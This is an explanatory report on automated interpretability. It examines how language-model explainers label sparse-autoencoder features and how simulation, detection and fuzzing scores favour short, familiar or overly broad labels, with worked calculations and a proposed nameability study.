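# Bias of automated feature labelling toward concepts that are easy to name

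## How are a model's features labelled and scored automatically?

Automated interpretability uses one language model to describe, in ordinary words, what the internal parts of another model respond to. Each description is then graded by how well it predicts when that part becomes active. Researchers adopted the method because a large model has far more parts than people could inspect by hand. They now use the grades to judge which parts they understand and to compare techniques for finding parts.

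The grade applies to a feature's description, so it may be higher for features that are easy to describe. A feature that responds to the days of the week has an obvious label. Another feature may behave just as regularly but respond to something that takes a paragraph to describe or that has no common name. To tell whether the two are graded alike, one has to know how the grades are produced.

### What a feature is

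A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and each entry in a list is a neuron. Some neurons can be interpreted individually, but many are "polysemantic", meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) starts from the common hypothesis that this happens because a model may represent more things than it has neurons, by giving each thing its own direction in the space of activations, spread across many neurons.

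A feature, which some papers call a "latent", is a direction or unit inside the model whose activation researchers can measure on each piece of text. The standard tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues described the version below in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), where they applied it to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.

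Let $x$ be the list of activations at one token. The SAE first computes an activation for every feature $i$ in the dictionary:

$$f_i(x) = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

The weights $w_i$ and the offset $b_i$ come from training. The SAE then rebuilds $x$ from the active features, where $d_i$ is the direction belonging to feature $i$ and $c$ is a constant:

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all of these numbers so as to make the following quantity small on average:

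$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises heavy use of features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. In the resulting dictionary, only a small fraction of the features are active at any one token.

This training doesn't use human concepts. It produces a numbered list of directions, and someone still has to find out what activates each one. In the dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, feature number 31,164,353 turned out to be active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge.

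Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token. In the largest dictionary, 65% of features were not active on any token in a sample of 10 million, which leaves nearly 12 million to label. Labelling them at one minute each would take one person about a century of full-time work.

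### From passages to a label

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) described an automatic procedure for labelling and scoring neurons. Cunningham and colleagues applied it to SAE features the same year, and later pipelines have mostly kept its outline. The open-source pipeline in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) is convenient to follow because they published their prompts in full.

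The pipeline first runs the model under study on 10 million tokens of web text and records where each feature is active. This still yields few examples of rare features. In a dictionary of about 131,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 9B, an average of 30% of the features in each layer were active no more than 200 times, and 15% were never active.

A language model called the explainer then writes the label. Paulo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B and showed it 40 passages of 32 tokens for each feature, with the active tokens between markers and their strengths listed underneath. Their prompt includes an example with three passages, where the marked words are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and the correct label is given as "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment." They also instruct the explainer to keep its labels concise and not to list several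 possible interpretations.

The label depends a good deal on which passages the explainer sees. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), Bills and colleagues showed their explainer only the five 64-token excerpts on which the neuron was most active. Paulo and colleagues compared using the passages with the strongest activations to using a sample from the whole range of activation strengths. For one feature, the strongest passages led to a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. The wider sample led to a label that also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and this label was more accurate on both of their tests (0.95 against 0.80 on one, 0.93 against 0.74 on the other). For another feature, the strongest passages gave a much better label, and the wider sample seems only to have confused the explainer.

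Some newer systems revise their first labels. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes DAFI, an agent that does this over several rounds. On 100 features, DAFI's labels of what a feature responds to scored 91.4% on the paper's measure, compared with 78.3% for SAGE, an earlier method.

However the label was produced, it then goes to a scorer, a language model that reads the label and a set of test passages and predicts where the feature is active. The scorer can't see the feature's activations. The label's score is the degree to which these predictions match the feature's actual activations.

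### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

There are three common ways of making that comparison. The original one is simulation, in which the scorer predicts a number for every token. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted activations $\hat{a}_t$ and the true ones $a_t$. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, writes it out as OpenAI's code computes it, with the tokens of all test passages pooled together. In a slightly simpler notation:

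$$r=\frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

The bars stand for averages. A score of 1 means the predictions and the true values have a perfect positive linear relation, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

In this invented example, the label is "words about returning something" and the only test passage has eight tokens. Activations run from 0 to 10. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025), among others, converts raw values to this scale before showing them to an explainer. Both columns of activations happen to average 2.

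| Token | True | Predicted | True minus mean | Predicted minus mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| sent | 2 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| parcel | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| back | 10 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 48 |
| to | 4 | 0 | 2 | −2 | −4 |
| him | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| yesterday | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 4 |

The products add up to 60. The squared deviations add up to 88 for the true values and 72 for the predicted ones, so the score is $60/\sqrt{88 \times 72}$, or about 0.75. Most of the score comes from the token "back", where the scorer correctly placed the peak. The scorer rated "sent" too high and missed the weaker activation on "to", which lowered the score a little. Halving every prediction would leave the score unchanged, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. With the label "physical objects", a scorer might put 8 on "parcel" and 0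 everywhere else, and the score would drop to about −0.23.

Real test sets are only somewhat larger. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) report in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* that OpenAI based each score on ten excerpts, five that activate the neuron most strongly and five drawn at random.

Detection asks an easier question. The scorer reads the label and some whole passages, and answers yes or no for each: does this passage activate the feature? In one of the practice items that Paulo and colleagues use, the label concerns positions in American football, specifically the tight end. A passage that mentions "Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski" should get a yes, and one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings* should get a no. Chen defines the detection score as balanced accuracy:

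$$\text{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{share of active passages given a yes} + \text{share of inactive passages given a no}\big)$$

Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5. Averaging the accuracy on active and inactive passages matters because test sets are often lopsided. In a 2024 post that introduced both detection and fuzzing, the research group EleutherAI used 50 active passages and 20 inactive ones per feature. If a scorer says yes to 40 of the 50 and no to 15 of the 20, its balanced accuracy is (0.80 + 0.75)/2, or about 0.78. A scorer that always says yes would be right on 71% of the passages, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5.

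However, papers report different statistics. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) uses the F1 score, which is twice the number of correct yeses divided by the sum of that doubled number and all the errors. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) uses AUC, the chance that the scorer ranks a random active passage above a random inactive one. In the example just given, F1 would be 0.84, and a scorer that always says yes would get 0.83. A detection score of 0.8 therefore means little unless the reader knows which statistic it is.

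Fuzzing applies the same yes-or-no format to individual tokens. Some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer judges whether they are the ones that activate the feature. For the football label, a mark around "tight end" is correct, while marks around "about" and "men" in a passage on coaching are incorrect. EleutherAI made its incorrect items by marking inactive tokens in active passages, as many as a typical passage has active tokens. In the pipelines that Chen examined, the incorrect marks are in passages where the feature is not active at all. The score is again balanced accuracy, calculated over correctly and incorrectly marked passages instead of active and inactive ones.

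Cost was a major reason for these two alternatives. EleutherAI estimated in 2024 that interpreting 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about 1,300 US dollars with its pipeline and Llama 3.1, compared with about 200,000 dollars using earlier methods. But the cheaper tests do not measure exactly the same thing as simulation. Paulo and colleagues scored 800 labels in several ways and found that fuzzing scores correlated fairly closely with simulation scores (a rank correlation of 0.75), while detection scores correlated much less (0.44).

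The same label can score well on one method and poorly on another. One feature's label began "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters". It scored 0.97 on fuzzing, since telling marked links from marked non-links is easy, but only 0.19 on simulation, where the scorer had to predict which parts of the link were active. Another label described verbs that link a subject to additional information. It scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, because such verbs appear in many kinds of passages and the label gives almost no indication of which ones activate the feature. When people rated how well labels fit the text, their ratings agreed best with fuzzing (0.69), and about equally with simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59). None of the three methods matches human judgement closely enough to be used to decide which of the other two is right when they disagree.

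### What OpenAI found in GPT-2

Bills and colleagues started this line of work by having GPT-4 write and score a label for every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. OpenAI announced that "over 1,000" of the 307,200 neurons had labels scoring at least 0.8 on simulation, or about a third of one percent. Huang and colleagues count 1,700, which is still under one percent. The average score was about 0.15, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), and scores fell in the model's deeper layers.

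OpenAI conceded that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly and that GPT-4 still wrote worse labels than people did. It also reported that most of the well-explained neurons were "not very interesting", and that its researchers had found many interesting neurons that GPT-4 did not understand. The researchers did not measure this, and "interesting" is a matter of taste, but their impressions are an early sign that high-scoring features might not be the ones worth knowing about.

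A high score also doesn't guarantee an accurate label. Huang and colleagues took 300 of the neurons scoring 0.8 or more and built new test sentences for each. Precision, the share of what a label covers that activates the neuron, was 0.64, and recall, the share of the neuron's activations that the label covers, was 0.50. Ten excerpts are too few to expose such errors reliably. If a label wrongly includes "2001" for a neuron that is active only on "2000", the mistake stays hidden unless "2001" occurs in the sample.

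Bills and colleagues also searched for directions in GPT-2's activation space that GPT-4 could describe well. Their experiment, summarised in *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), started from a random direction, had GPT-4 label it, adjusted the direction to raise the label's score, and repeated. In the layer they chose, directions found this way averaged 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the neurons. So GPT-2 does contain directions that GPT-4 can describe well. But because the procedure selects for such directions, it can't show how much of the model's activity they account for.

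OpenAI listed several reasons why short labels might fail. A neuron could be highly polysemantic, with too many meanings for one phrase, or it "could represent single concepts that humans don't understand or have words for". OpenAI gave no example of the second kind.

### What a low score could mean

Cunningham and colleagues printed the labels and simulation scores of the first five features in one of their dictionaries, rather than choosing appealing examples. A feature for the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55. One for the number 5, with some weaker activity on names, scored 0.57. The lowest score was −0.11, for a feature labelled "actions performed by a subject or object".

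That last feature might be noise, meaning it reflects no stable structure in the model and is perhaps only an artefact of how the dictionary was trained. If so, the low score is correct, because there is nothing to describe.

A feature with a low score might also be mislabelled. A better or longer description would capture it, but the explainer did not produce one or had no room for one. The missing description may concern what the feature makes the model write, rather than the text that activates it. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words related to reputation. Its detection score was only 0.6 because the passages that activated it had no simple pattern in common.

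The feature might also have a consistent pattern that someone could learn from examples but that no description of reasonable length conveys. It would look the same as the other two in a table of scores, although a test that shows examples without the label might identify it.

Finally, the feature and its label may both be fine, and the problem may be in the test. The scorer may have misread the label, or the sampled passages may have been unrepresentative. Van der Ben and colleagues found that pipeline choices such as the scorer and the passages together affected scores more than the design of the SAE did.

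The score of −0.11 is compatible with all of these possibilities, but they call for different responses. A researcher can discard a noise feature, and a stronger explainer might correctly label a mislabelled one. Better labelling would not help with a feature that has no words to describe it, and discarding that feature would lose something the model actually uses or represents.

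## Why do short, familiar descriptions earn higher scores?

None of the common scores rewards a label for being short. Paulo and colleagues note that their scoring methods ignore length, although they think shorter labels are generally more useful and plan to account for length later. Short, familiar labels get their advantage indirectly, from how the explainer writes them and which passages the scorer tests them on.

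Short, familiar descriptions score well for features whose activations all fall inside a familiar category. The category can be much broader than the feature, because the usual tests barely lower the score of a description that is too broad. A feature whose activations are spread over several categories scores much lower, since a short phrase will usually name only one of them.

### How the explainer arrives at a short label

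Paulo and colleagues' prompt asks the explainer for a concise label that describes what the examples have in common, without listing interpretations. It also lets the explainer leave uninformative examples unmentioned. These instructions cause no problem for a feature that is active on the days of the week. But suppose a feature is active on chess openings, Portuguese surnames, the word "although" and closing brackets. An accurate label would have to list all four, and the explainer may well interpret the prompt as forbidding that. It can instead name only one group or look for a phrase vague enough to cover them all.

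People write short labels too. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, analysed 722 labels that experts wrote by hand for features of two small language models. The average label was 2.98 words long, and 73% had three words or fewer. The experts could add a note to a label, and 39 of the 70 notes they wrote contained hedges such as "mostly" or "except". For example, one note on a feature labelled "plural nouns" mentioned algebra contexts. An automatic pipeline that keeps only the label would lose such qualifications.

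Most pipelines also give the explainer only passages that activate the feature. These show what the label should include but not what it should exclude. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) point out in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* that activating examples don't show how reliably a feature activates on similar texts. If the feature stays inactive on many of those texts, a label that describes the examples well will still be too broad.

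Using only the strongest activations to write a label can cause a different error. The label may be too narrow to cover the weaker activations, as with the label about buffers. The score won't reveal this error if the test passages also come from the top of the range, as they did in OpenAI's original method. A feature can then get a simple label and a high score because its strongest activations fit a simple pattern, even though the rest don't.

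For the feature related to food and leftovers, the wider sample only made the explainer's label worse. The label from the strongest passages scored 0.89 on both detection and fuzzing. The label from the wider sample, about words near prepositions, articles and expressions of quantity, scored 0.54 and 0.57, barely better than guessing. So a feature may need a clear pattern among its strongest activations to get a usable label. The pattern also has to be visible in a short extract. Paulo and colleagues expect their pipeline to do badly on features that depend on longer stretches of text.

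### How well the scorer can apply a label

A label helps the scorer only if the scorer can apply it. The detection prompt used by Paulo and colleagues gives "male pronouns" and "text with negative sentiment" as examples of what a label might describe. Language models have seen a lot of text about such categories. A hypothetical label such as "the last noun before a clause that contradicts the previous sentence" would be harder to apply, because the scorer would have to find the contradiction, then the start of the clause, then the noun, and could go wrong at each step.

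A familiar category would plausibly score higher than an equally accurate but unusual rule, but the evidence is indirect. EleutherAI gave the same labels to scorers of different sizes and got different scores. Paulo and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced higher simulation scores than Llama 3.1 70B. Some low scores must therefore reflect the scorer's limits rather than the label's accuracy. However, these comparisons average over all kinds of labels, so they don't show whether those limits lower scores more for unusual rules than for familiar categories.

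EleutherAI describes one feature that no ordinary scorer could handle. Like the feature for reputation, it has a clear effect on what the model writes but no clear pattern in the text that activates it. In a small model called Pythia, it makes words like "she" and "her" more likely to come next. EleutherAI gives its true label as "this feature promotes gendered pronouns", which is short and uses familiar words. But to predict where the feature is active, the scorer would have to work out when Pythia was about to favour a gendered pronoun. To score well, a short label must also describe something the scorer can recognise in the text.

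### The "stop" feature and recall bias

The best-known example of a label that scores too well comes from OpenAI's work on GPT-2. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". A label that covered every instance of "stop" still got a high score. Bills and colleagues credit their co-author Leo Gao with discovering a "don't stop" neuron and with first noticing that the automatic labels were too broad.

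EleutherAI uses a version of this example, in which the feature is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", to show two ways a label can fail:

- The label "the word *stop*" is too broad. It has full recall, because it covers every activation, but low precision, because it also covers "bus stop" and "stop the car".
- The label "*stop* after *don't*" is too narrow. It has full precision, but it misses every "won't stop".

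In a typical test, about half of the passages activate the feature and the rest are random passages that don't, known as negatives. With the broad label, the scorer correctly predicts activity in all of the active passages, since each contains "stop", and no activity in nearly all of the negatives, which rarely contain the word. The mistake would only show up on a passage like "the bus stop was empty", and the test probably doesn't include one.

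However, every "won't stop" in the test counts against the narrow label, and there will be many of them because half the test passages activate the feature.

This is recall bias, meaning that the score depends much more on whether the label covers the feature's activations than on whether it also covers text where the feature is inactive. Gao and colleagues identified the problem in simulation scores, and EleutherAI acknowledges that detection and fuzzing have it too. In fuzzing, the incorrect marks are on randomly chosen words, which will seldom be another "stop". Paulo and colleagues note that most features are active in less than 0.1% of their data. Random negatives therefore can't show whether a feature responds to a word in general or only in a particular context.

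### How large the effect is

The definitions of the scores are enough to estimate the size of this effect. The calculation below is original to this report. It assumes that the feature is either active or inactive on each passage, that the label either covers a passage or doesn't, and that the scorer applies the label perfectly. Real activations vary in strength, but Paulo and colleagues argue that a yes-or-no prediction could capture most of the variance of such sparse features.

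Let $q$ be the share of all passages on which the feature is active, $R$ the label's recall and $P$ its precision. The feature is active and the label applies on a share $qR$ of passages. Since that is a fraction $P$ of everything the label covers, the label covers a share $qR/P$ in total. Putting these quantities into the formula for the correlation gives

$$r=\frac{qR-q\cdot qR/P}{\sqrt{q(1-q)\cdot\frac{qR}{P}\left(1-\frac{qR}{P}\right)}}=\sqrt{RP}\cdot\frac{1-q/P}{\sqrt{(1-q)(1-qR/P)}}$$

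If the feature is rare, so that $q$ is much smaller than $P$, the last fraction is close to 1. On natural text, the correlation is then about

$$r\approx\sqrt{RP}$$

Recall and precision matter equally here. Balanced accuracy is different, because it depends on the false-positive rate $F$, the share of inactive passages that the label wrongly covers:

$$F=\frac{qR(1-P)}{P(1-q)},\qquad \text{BA}=\tfrac12\,(R+1-F)$$

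Precision affects balanced accuracy only through $F$, which has $q$ as a factor. For a rare feature, $F$ is therefore tiny unless precision is extremely low, and balanced accuracy is roughly $(1+R)/2$.

Suppose two features are each active on one passage in a thousand ($q = 0.001$). The first has a broad, familiar label, such as "the word *stop*". The label fits every passage that activates the feature, but only a tenth of the passages it fits activate the feature. The second feature responds equally often to four unrelated things, and its label correctly names one of them.

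| | Broad label | Label for one of four triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0.25 |
| Precision | 0.1 | 1 |
| Share of all passages covered | 1% | 0.025% |
| Correlation on natural text | about 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Balanced accuracy, random negatives | 0.995 | 0.625 |
| Correlation on a half-active test set | 0.99 | 0.38 |

On natural text, the label that names one of the four triggers scores higher than the broad label. On a balanced test with random negatives, the broad label scores almost perfectly, and the one-trigger label does only modestly better than guessing. The bottom row shows that the order also reverses under correlation once half of the test passages activate the feature, so the reversal isn't caused by switching from correlation to balanced accuracy.

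The broad label could be far worse and still score well. If it were right only one time in a hundred, its balanced accuracy would be 0.95, while its correlation on natural text would fall to about 0.09. Its balanced accuracy would drop to 0.625 only if it covered three quarters of all text.

These are also averages, and a particular test may miss the error entirely. With the broad label, there is an 83% chance that 20 random negatives, the number EleutherAI used per feature, include no passage the label wrongly covers. With 100 negatives per feature, the number Paulo and colleagues used, the chance is 40%.

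The calculation also shows that a longer, more accurate label sometimes barely raises the detection score. Suppose someone improves "the word *stop*" to "*stop* after *don't* or *won't*", so that both recall and precision are 1. The correlation on natural text rises from 0.32 to 1, but balanced accuracy rises only from 0.995 to 1. A researcher who uses detection scores to choose between prompts would hardly notice the improvement, and might prefer the shorter label anyway.

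For the feature with four triggers, a label that listed all four would score 1 on every measure, while the label that names one has a balanced accuracy of 0.625. The usual tests therefore lower a short label's score only slightly when it leaves out a condition, but a lot when it leaves out an alternative. Features that only need a condition added to a familiar category will look well explained even when the label omits that condition.

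The false-positive rate also falls as $q$ falls, so a feature ten times rarer, with a label of the same precision, has a false-positive rate ten times lower. This fits Gao and colleagues' warning that the problem gets worse in larger dictionaries, where features are sparser and more specific.

### Which scores detect a label that is too broad?

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 scores for this kind of error, using units from both vision and language models. In one test, they took the correct label for each unit and removed about half of the inputs it covered, making it too narrow. In the other, they added random inputs to the correct label until it covered about twice as many, making it too broad. A reliable score should fall in both cases, so they counted how often each score fell by more than 0.001.

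They also ran a separate test on units whose function was already known, such as the output units of an image classifier. Here they asked how well each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect and random guessing is near 0. The results for five of the scores were:

| Score | Fell when label was too narrow | Fell when label was too broad | Ranking of known labels |
|---|---|---|---|
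| Correlation, natural sample | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | 0.80 |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | 0.77 |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.81 |

The first two rows both use correlation, but on different samples. The second row's sample was half random inputs and half inputs from the 0.2% that activated the unit most strongly, similar to the mix OpenAI used for simulation. With that sample, correlation often failed to detect labels that were too broad, and it was much worse at picking out the correct labels.

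Oikarinen and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to how rarely some units are active. In their theoretical tests, every score except recall detected an overly broad label when the unit was active on more than 10% of inputs. For rarer units, the drop in balanced accuracy and AUC approached zero. The formulas above give the same result. At $q = 0.001$, doubling the number of inputs a perfect label covers lowers balanced accuracy by only 0.0005, which is below their threshold.

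Oikarinen and colleagues report essentially the same results when they repeat the test with real broader categories, such as "animals" for a unit that is active only on dogs, instead of adding random inputs to the label. This version may be more realistic, since a real label that is too broad is usually a recognisable category.

F1 and correlation did well in these tests because the samples kept the natural proportion of active inputs. They lose this advantage on a balanced test set with random negatives, where the two example labels would have F1 scores of about 0.995 and 0.40. Researchers who report F1 therefore still need to say how they chose their negatives.

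One earlier result doesn't fit recall bias as well. If high simulation scores went mainly to broad labels, the top-scoring labels for GPT-2 neurons should have higher recall than precision, but Huang and colleagues found the reverse. This is probably because OpenAI wrote and tested its labels on the strongest activations, so a label could miss weaker ones with little effect on its score. Testing on random negatives also makes it hard to detect what a label wrongly includes. Many of the best-scoring labels seem to have both included inputs they shouldn't have and missed weaker activations.

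### Harder negatives

A natural solution is to test a label on the passages where it is most likely to be wrong. For "the word *stop*", these are passages that contain "stop" but don't activate the feature. If all the negatives are like this, the scorer marks them all as matches, the false-positive rate $F$ is 1, and balanced accuracy falls from 0.995 to 0.5, the same as guessing. The label that covers only one of four triggers produces no false positives, so harder negatives leave its balanced accuracy at 0.625.

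A few hard negatives are not enough to bring the broad label's score below the other label's. If a share $m$ of the negatives matches the broad label and the rest are random, the broad label's balanced accuracy is about $1 - m/2$. It would still score 0.75 with half of the negatives matched, and it drops below the other label only when more than three quarters are matched.

In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) use similarity to find "close negative" sentences, which are better than random ones at showing that a label is wrong. They report that this exposes biases in existing methods. Their labels also have several components, which their explainer refines over several rounds, giving a feature with more than one trigger a better chance of an accurate label.

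Hard negatives can also come from the dictionary itself. EleutherAI proposed using passages that activate a neighbouring feature, one whose direction in the model is similar. McCann proposes a related test, in which the scorer must tell passages that activate only the feature from passages that activate only its neighbour. A label that is equally true of both would score about 0.5. McCann estimates that the test takes roughly 32 times as much compute as a single detection score, and has not yet run it with a language model as scorer.

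Hard negatives can also give a good label a low score. Suppose a label has full recall and is right nine times out of ten, which is very good by the standards of this field. If the negatives are all passages that the label wrongly covers, it scores 0.5, the same as a label with full recall that is right one time in ten. The score shows that both labels make mistakes but not how often. Scores on matched negatives therefore aren't comparable with scores on random negatives.

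One could measure a label's precision, and so how often it is wrong, by finding the passages in ordinary text that fit it and counting how many activate the feature. Gao and colleagues considered this extremely expensive with GPT-4 as the scorer, so they used much cheaper labels made of short token patterns with wildcards. One feature's pattern had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while another's had 0.06 and 0.05. They describe these patterns as much less expressive than English labels, so a low result may only mean that the feature doesn't depend on particular words.

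Another test has a language model write new passages that fit the label and checks whether they activate the feature. EleutherAI tried this with 300 labels, asking for ten passages each, and a significant fraction of the labels did not produce passages that activated their feature. The labels may have left out essential context, as "the word *stop*" does, or the model may have written poor examples. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that tests based on generated text have the opposite bias, toward labels that are too specific. A model given "*stop* after *don't*" would write only passages that activate the feature, so the test would not reveal that the label omits "won't".

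### Discarding features without a good label

A biased score does more damage when researchers use it to decide which features to keep. Paulo and colleagues remark that cheap scoring makes it easy to filter out bad labels. Filtering is reasonable if someone then writes better labels. But if researchers discard the features along with their labels, the remaining features are no longer a fair sample of the dictionary.

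Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BEHAVIORBOX*, describe a procedure that does discard features. They wanted to find the kinds of text on which one language model predicts words better than another. They trained an SAE with 3,000 features on representations of words in context, combined with the probabilities that the two models gave to each word. The features therefore describe groups of words and not the internal parts of either model, but Tjuatja and Neubig label them in much the same way as the pipelines above:

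1. For each feature, they collect up to 50 words with the highest activations, and they drop features with fewer than 10 activations.
2. They keep only features on which the two models differ clearly.
3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet decides whether the words form a coherent group and, if so, writes a label.
4. In a second round, Claude keeps the label, replaces it or rejects the feature as incoherent.
5. The authors correct labels that are slightly wrong. They throw out a feature if its label can't be corrected, for example because it fits fewer than 10 of the examples.

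This makes sense for their purpose of giving people a readable list of differences between models. But every feature that remains by the third step already marks a clear difference between the two models, so whether it reaches the final list depends on whether Claude and the authors can describe it. The list can show that one model is better at archaic spelling, for instance, without showing that most differences between the models are that easy to describe.

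*SAEVerbalizer* (2026), which presents a method for generating labels, filters features with a language model that receives each feature's label and examples. The model is prompted to judge whether the feature is "high-quality and monosemantic", to be cautious about vague labels, and to accept a comma-separated list only if the items describe a single property. A feature with four unrelated triggers would probably fail even if its label listed all four correctly. That may be intended, since such a feature isn't monosemantic. But the same rule could also remove a feature with a single property if the explainer found no name for that property and listed examples instead.

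A filter like this can make familiar concepts seem much more common than they are. Suppose half of the features in a dictionary fit a familiar category, and 90% of those pass the filter but only 30% of the others do. Three quarters of the features that passed would then fit a familiar category. Someone who studied only the features that passed would conclude that the model mostly uses familiar concepts, and could correct the estimate only by knowing how many features of each kind the filter had removed.

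## Has the advantage of easily named features been measured?

The pass rates in that example, 90% and 30%, were invented. To find real ones, researchers would have to measure how easy each feature is to name, separately from the score its label gets. No published study seems to have done this for language model features, although one could be in the appendix of a paper on another topic. But psychologists have been measuring how easily people can name things since the 1950s, and most of their method would also work on features.

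### How psychologists measure nameability

In *A study in language and cognition*, Brown and Lenneberg (1954) tested whether people recognise a colour better when it is easy to put into words. Gibson outlines the experiment for students in *Color language*. People named colour chips as quickly as they could, and a chip's codability was how much they agreed on its name. For the recognition task, people saw a colour, waited, and then tried to pick it out of an array. They tended to do better with the more codable colours.

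Agreement on a name is still the usual measure. Lachman, Shaffer and Hennrikus used it for pictures in *Language and cognition*, and Kandel and Snedeker (2025) used it in *Cascaded processing develops by five years of age* when comparing how adults and five-year-olds name things. But agreement on the most common name doesn't fully capture the effect of alternative names. In *Timed picture naming in seven languages*, Bates and colleagues (2003) found that the number of alternative names for a picture had a large effect on naming time, even after they controlled for agreement on the main name.

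Zettersten and Lupyan (2020), in *Finding categories through words*, therefore consider two measures. Modal agreement is the share of people who give the most common name. Simpson's diversity index, which they borrowed from ecology, also takes the other names into account. If $N$ people name something and $n_i$ of them use name $i$, the index is

$$D=\frac{\sum_i n_i(n_i-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

$D$ is the chance that two people picked at random gave the same name. Suppose six people out of ten call a colour "red" and four call it "pink". Modal agreement, the share who gave the most common name, is 0.6, and $D$ is (30 + 12)/90, or 0.47. If the other four instead say "pink", "ruby", "carmine" and "crimson", modal agreement is still 0.6, but $D$ falls to 30/90, or 0.33.

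Both measures describe a group, and people in a group can disagree even when each of them has a ready name, as with "handbag" and "purse". But Zettersten and Lupyan cite a good deal of evidence that when people disagree on a name for something, each of them usually finds it hard to name.

They then tested whether nameability affects learning. Participants sorted circles made of three coloured segments into two categories, and the colour of one segment always indicated the category. One group saw colours such as blue and orange, whose names 80% to 85% of people agree on. The other saw colours such as a pinkish grey, for which no name reached 10% agreement. The rule was equally simple for both groups, but the first sorted 84.0% of the circles correctly and the second 67.7%.

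The easily named colours might have been easier to tell apart, so in a second experiment Zettersten and Lupyan made the two deciding colours red and brown. These are closer together on a standard scale of colour difference than the two hard-to-name colours. The advantage shrank but remained, at 82.7% against 75.0%. Across all seven experiments, the effect ranged from 0.46 to 1.12 standard deviations. The smallest effect came from a particularly strict comparison, in which the hard-to-name shapes were rotated versions of the easy ones. Zettersten and colleagues (2023) later found an effect of 1.06 in adults and 0.57 in children.

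Like these participants, an explainer must find a rule from examples. It must then convey that rule to a scorer through a label, and a colour study by Agrillo and Roberson (2009), *Colour language and colour cognition*, is a closer parallel for this step. They compared typical examples of the basic English colour categories with less typical ones. People communicated the typical colours faster, more accurately and in fewer words, whatever other colours were in the array. But when the other colours were a random mixture, people recognised the typical colours no better than the less typical ones, even though the less typical ones were still harder to describe.

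If language models behave like people here, features that are hard to name should get worse labels and lower scores even when their activations follow a regular pattern. This prediction comes from experiments on people, so it needs to be tested on models.

### What a study of features would need

Zettersten and Lupyan could choose colours that differed in nameability and were closely matched in other ways. Researchers can't choose a model's features so freely, but they can use regression to compare features that are otherwise alike. For each feature $i$, let $S_i$ be its label's score, $D_i$ the naming agreement, $L_i$ the length of the label, $q_i$ the share of text on which the feature is active, and $C_i$ the consistency of the passages that activate it. The model would be

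$$S_i=\beta_0+\beta_1D_i+\beta_2L_i+\beta_3\log q_i+\beta_4C_i+\gamma_{\text{layer}(i)}+\varepsilon_i$$

where $\gamma$ allows each layer its own average score and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever remains unexplained. The number of interest is $\beta_1$. It estimates how much higher a feature scores if everyone gives it the same name than if everyone gives it a different one, when the two features match on everything else in the equation.

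To get $D_i$, several people or language models would each see the same passages and write a short name for the feature. Researchers can count exact matches between colour names because most are one or two words, but explainers often write whole sentences, which almost never match word for word. Someone who doesn't know the scores would have to decide whether names such as "plural nouns" and "nouns in the plural" count as the same. Agreement between models would also need to be checked against agreement between people, because models trained on similar text may all produce the same vague phrase.

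The existing evidence on human agreement doesn't tell us whether people would write the same interpretation of a feature, because it comes from ratings of interpretations that already existed. For *From Input to Output*, two researchers independently rated the plausibility of interpretations of 40 features on a scale of one to five. Their ratings were within one point of each other for 92.5% of the features.

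Consistency is the most important control. If a feature is noise, people will give it many different names and its label will score badly. Without $C_i$ in the equation, a dictionary with many noise features would produce a large $\beta_1$ even if nameability had no effect.

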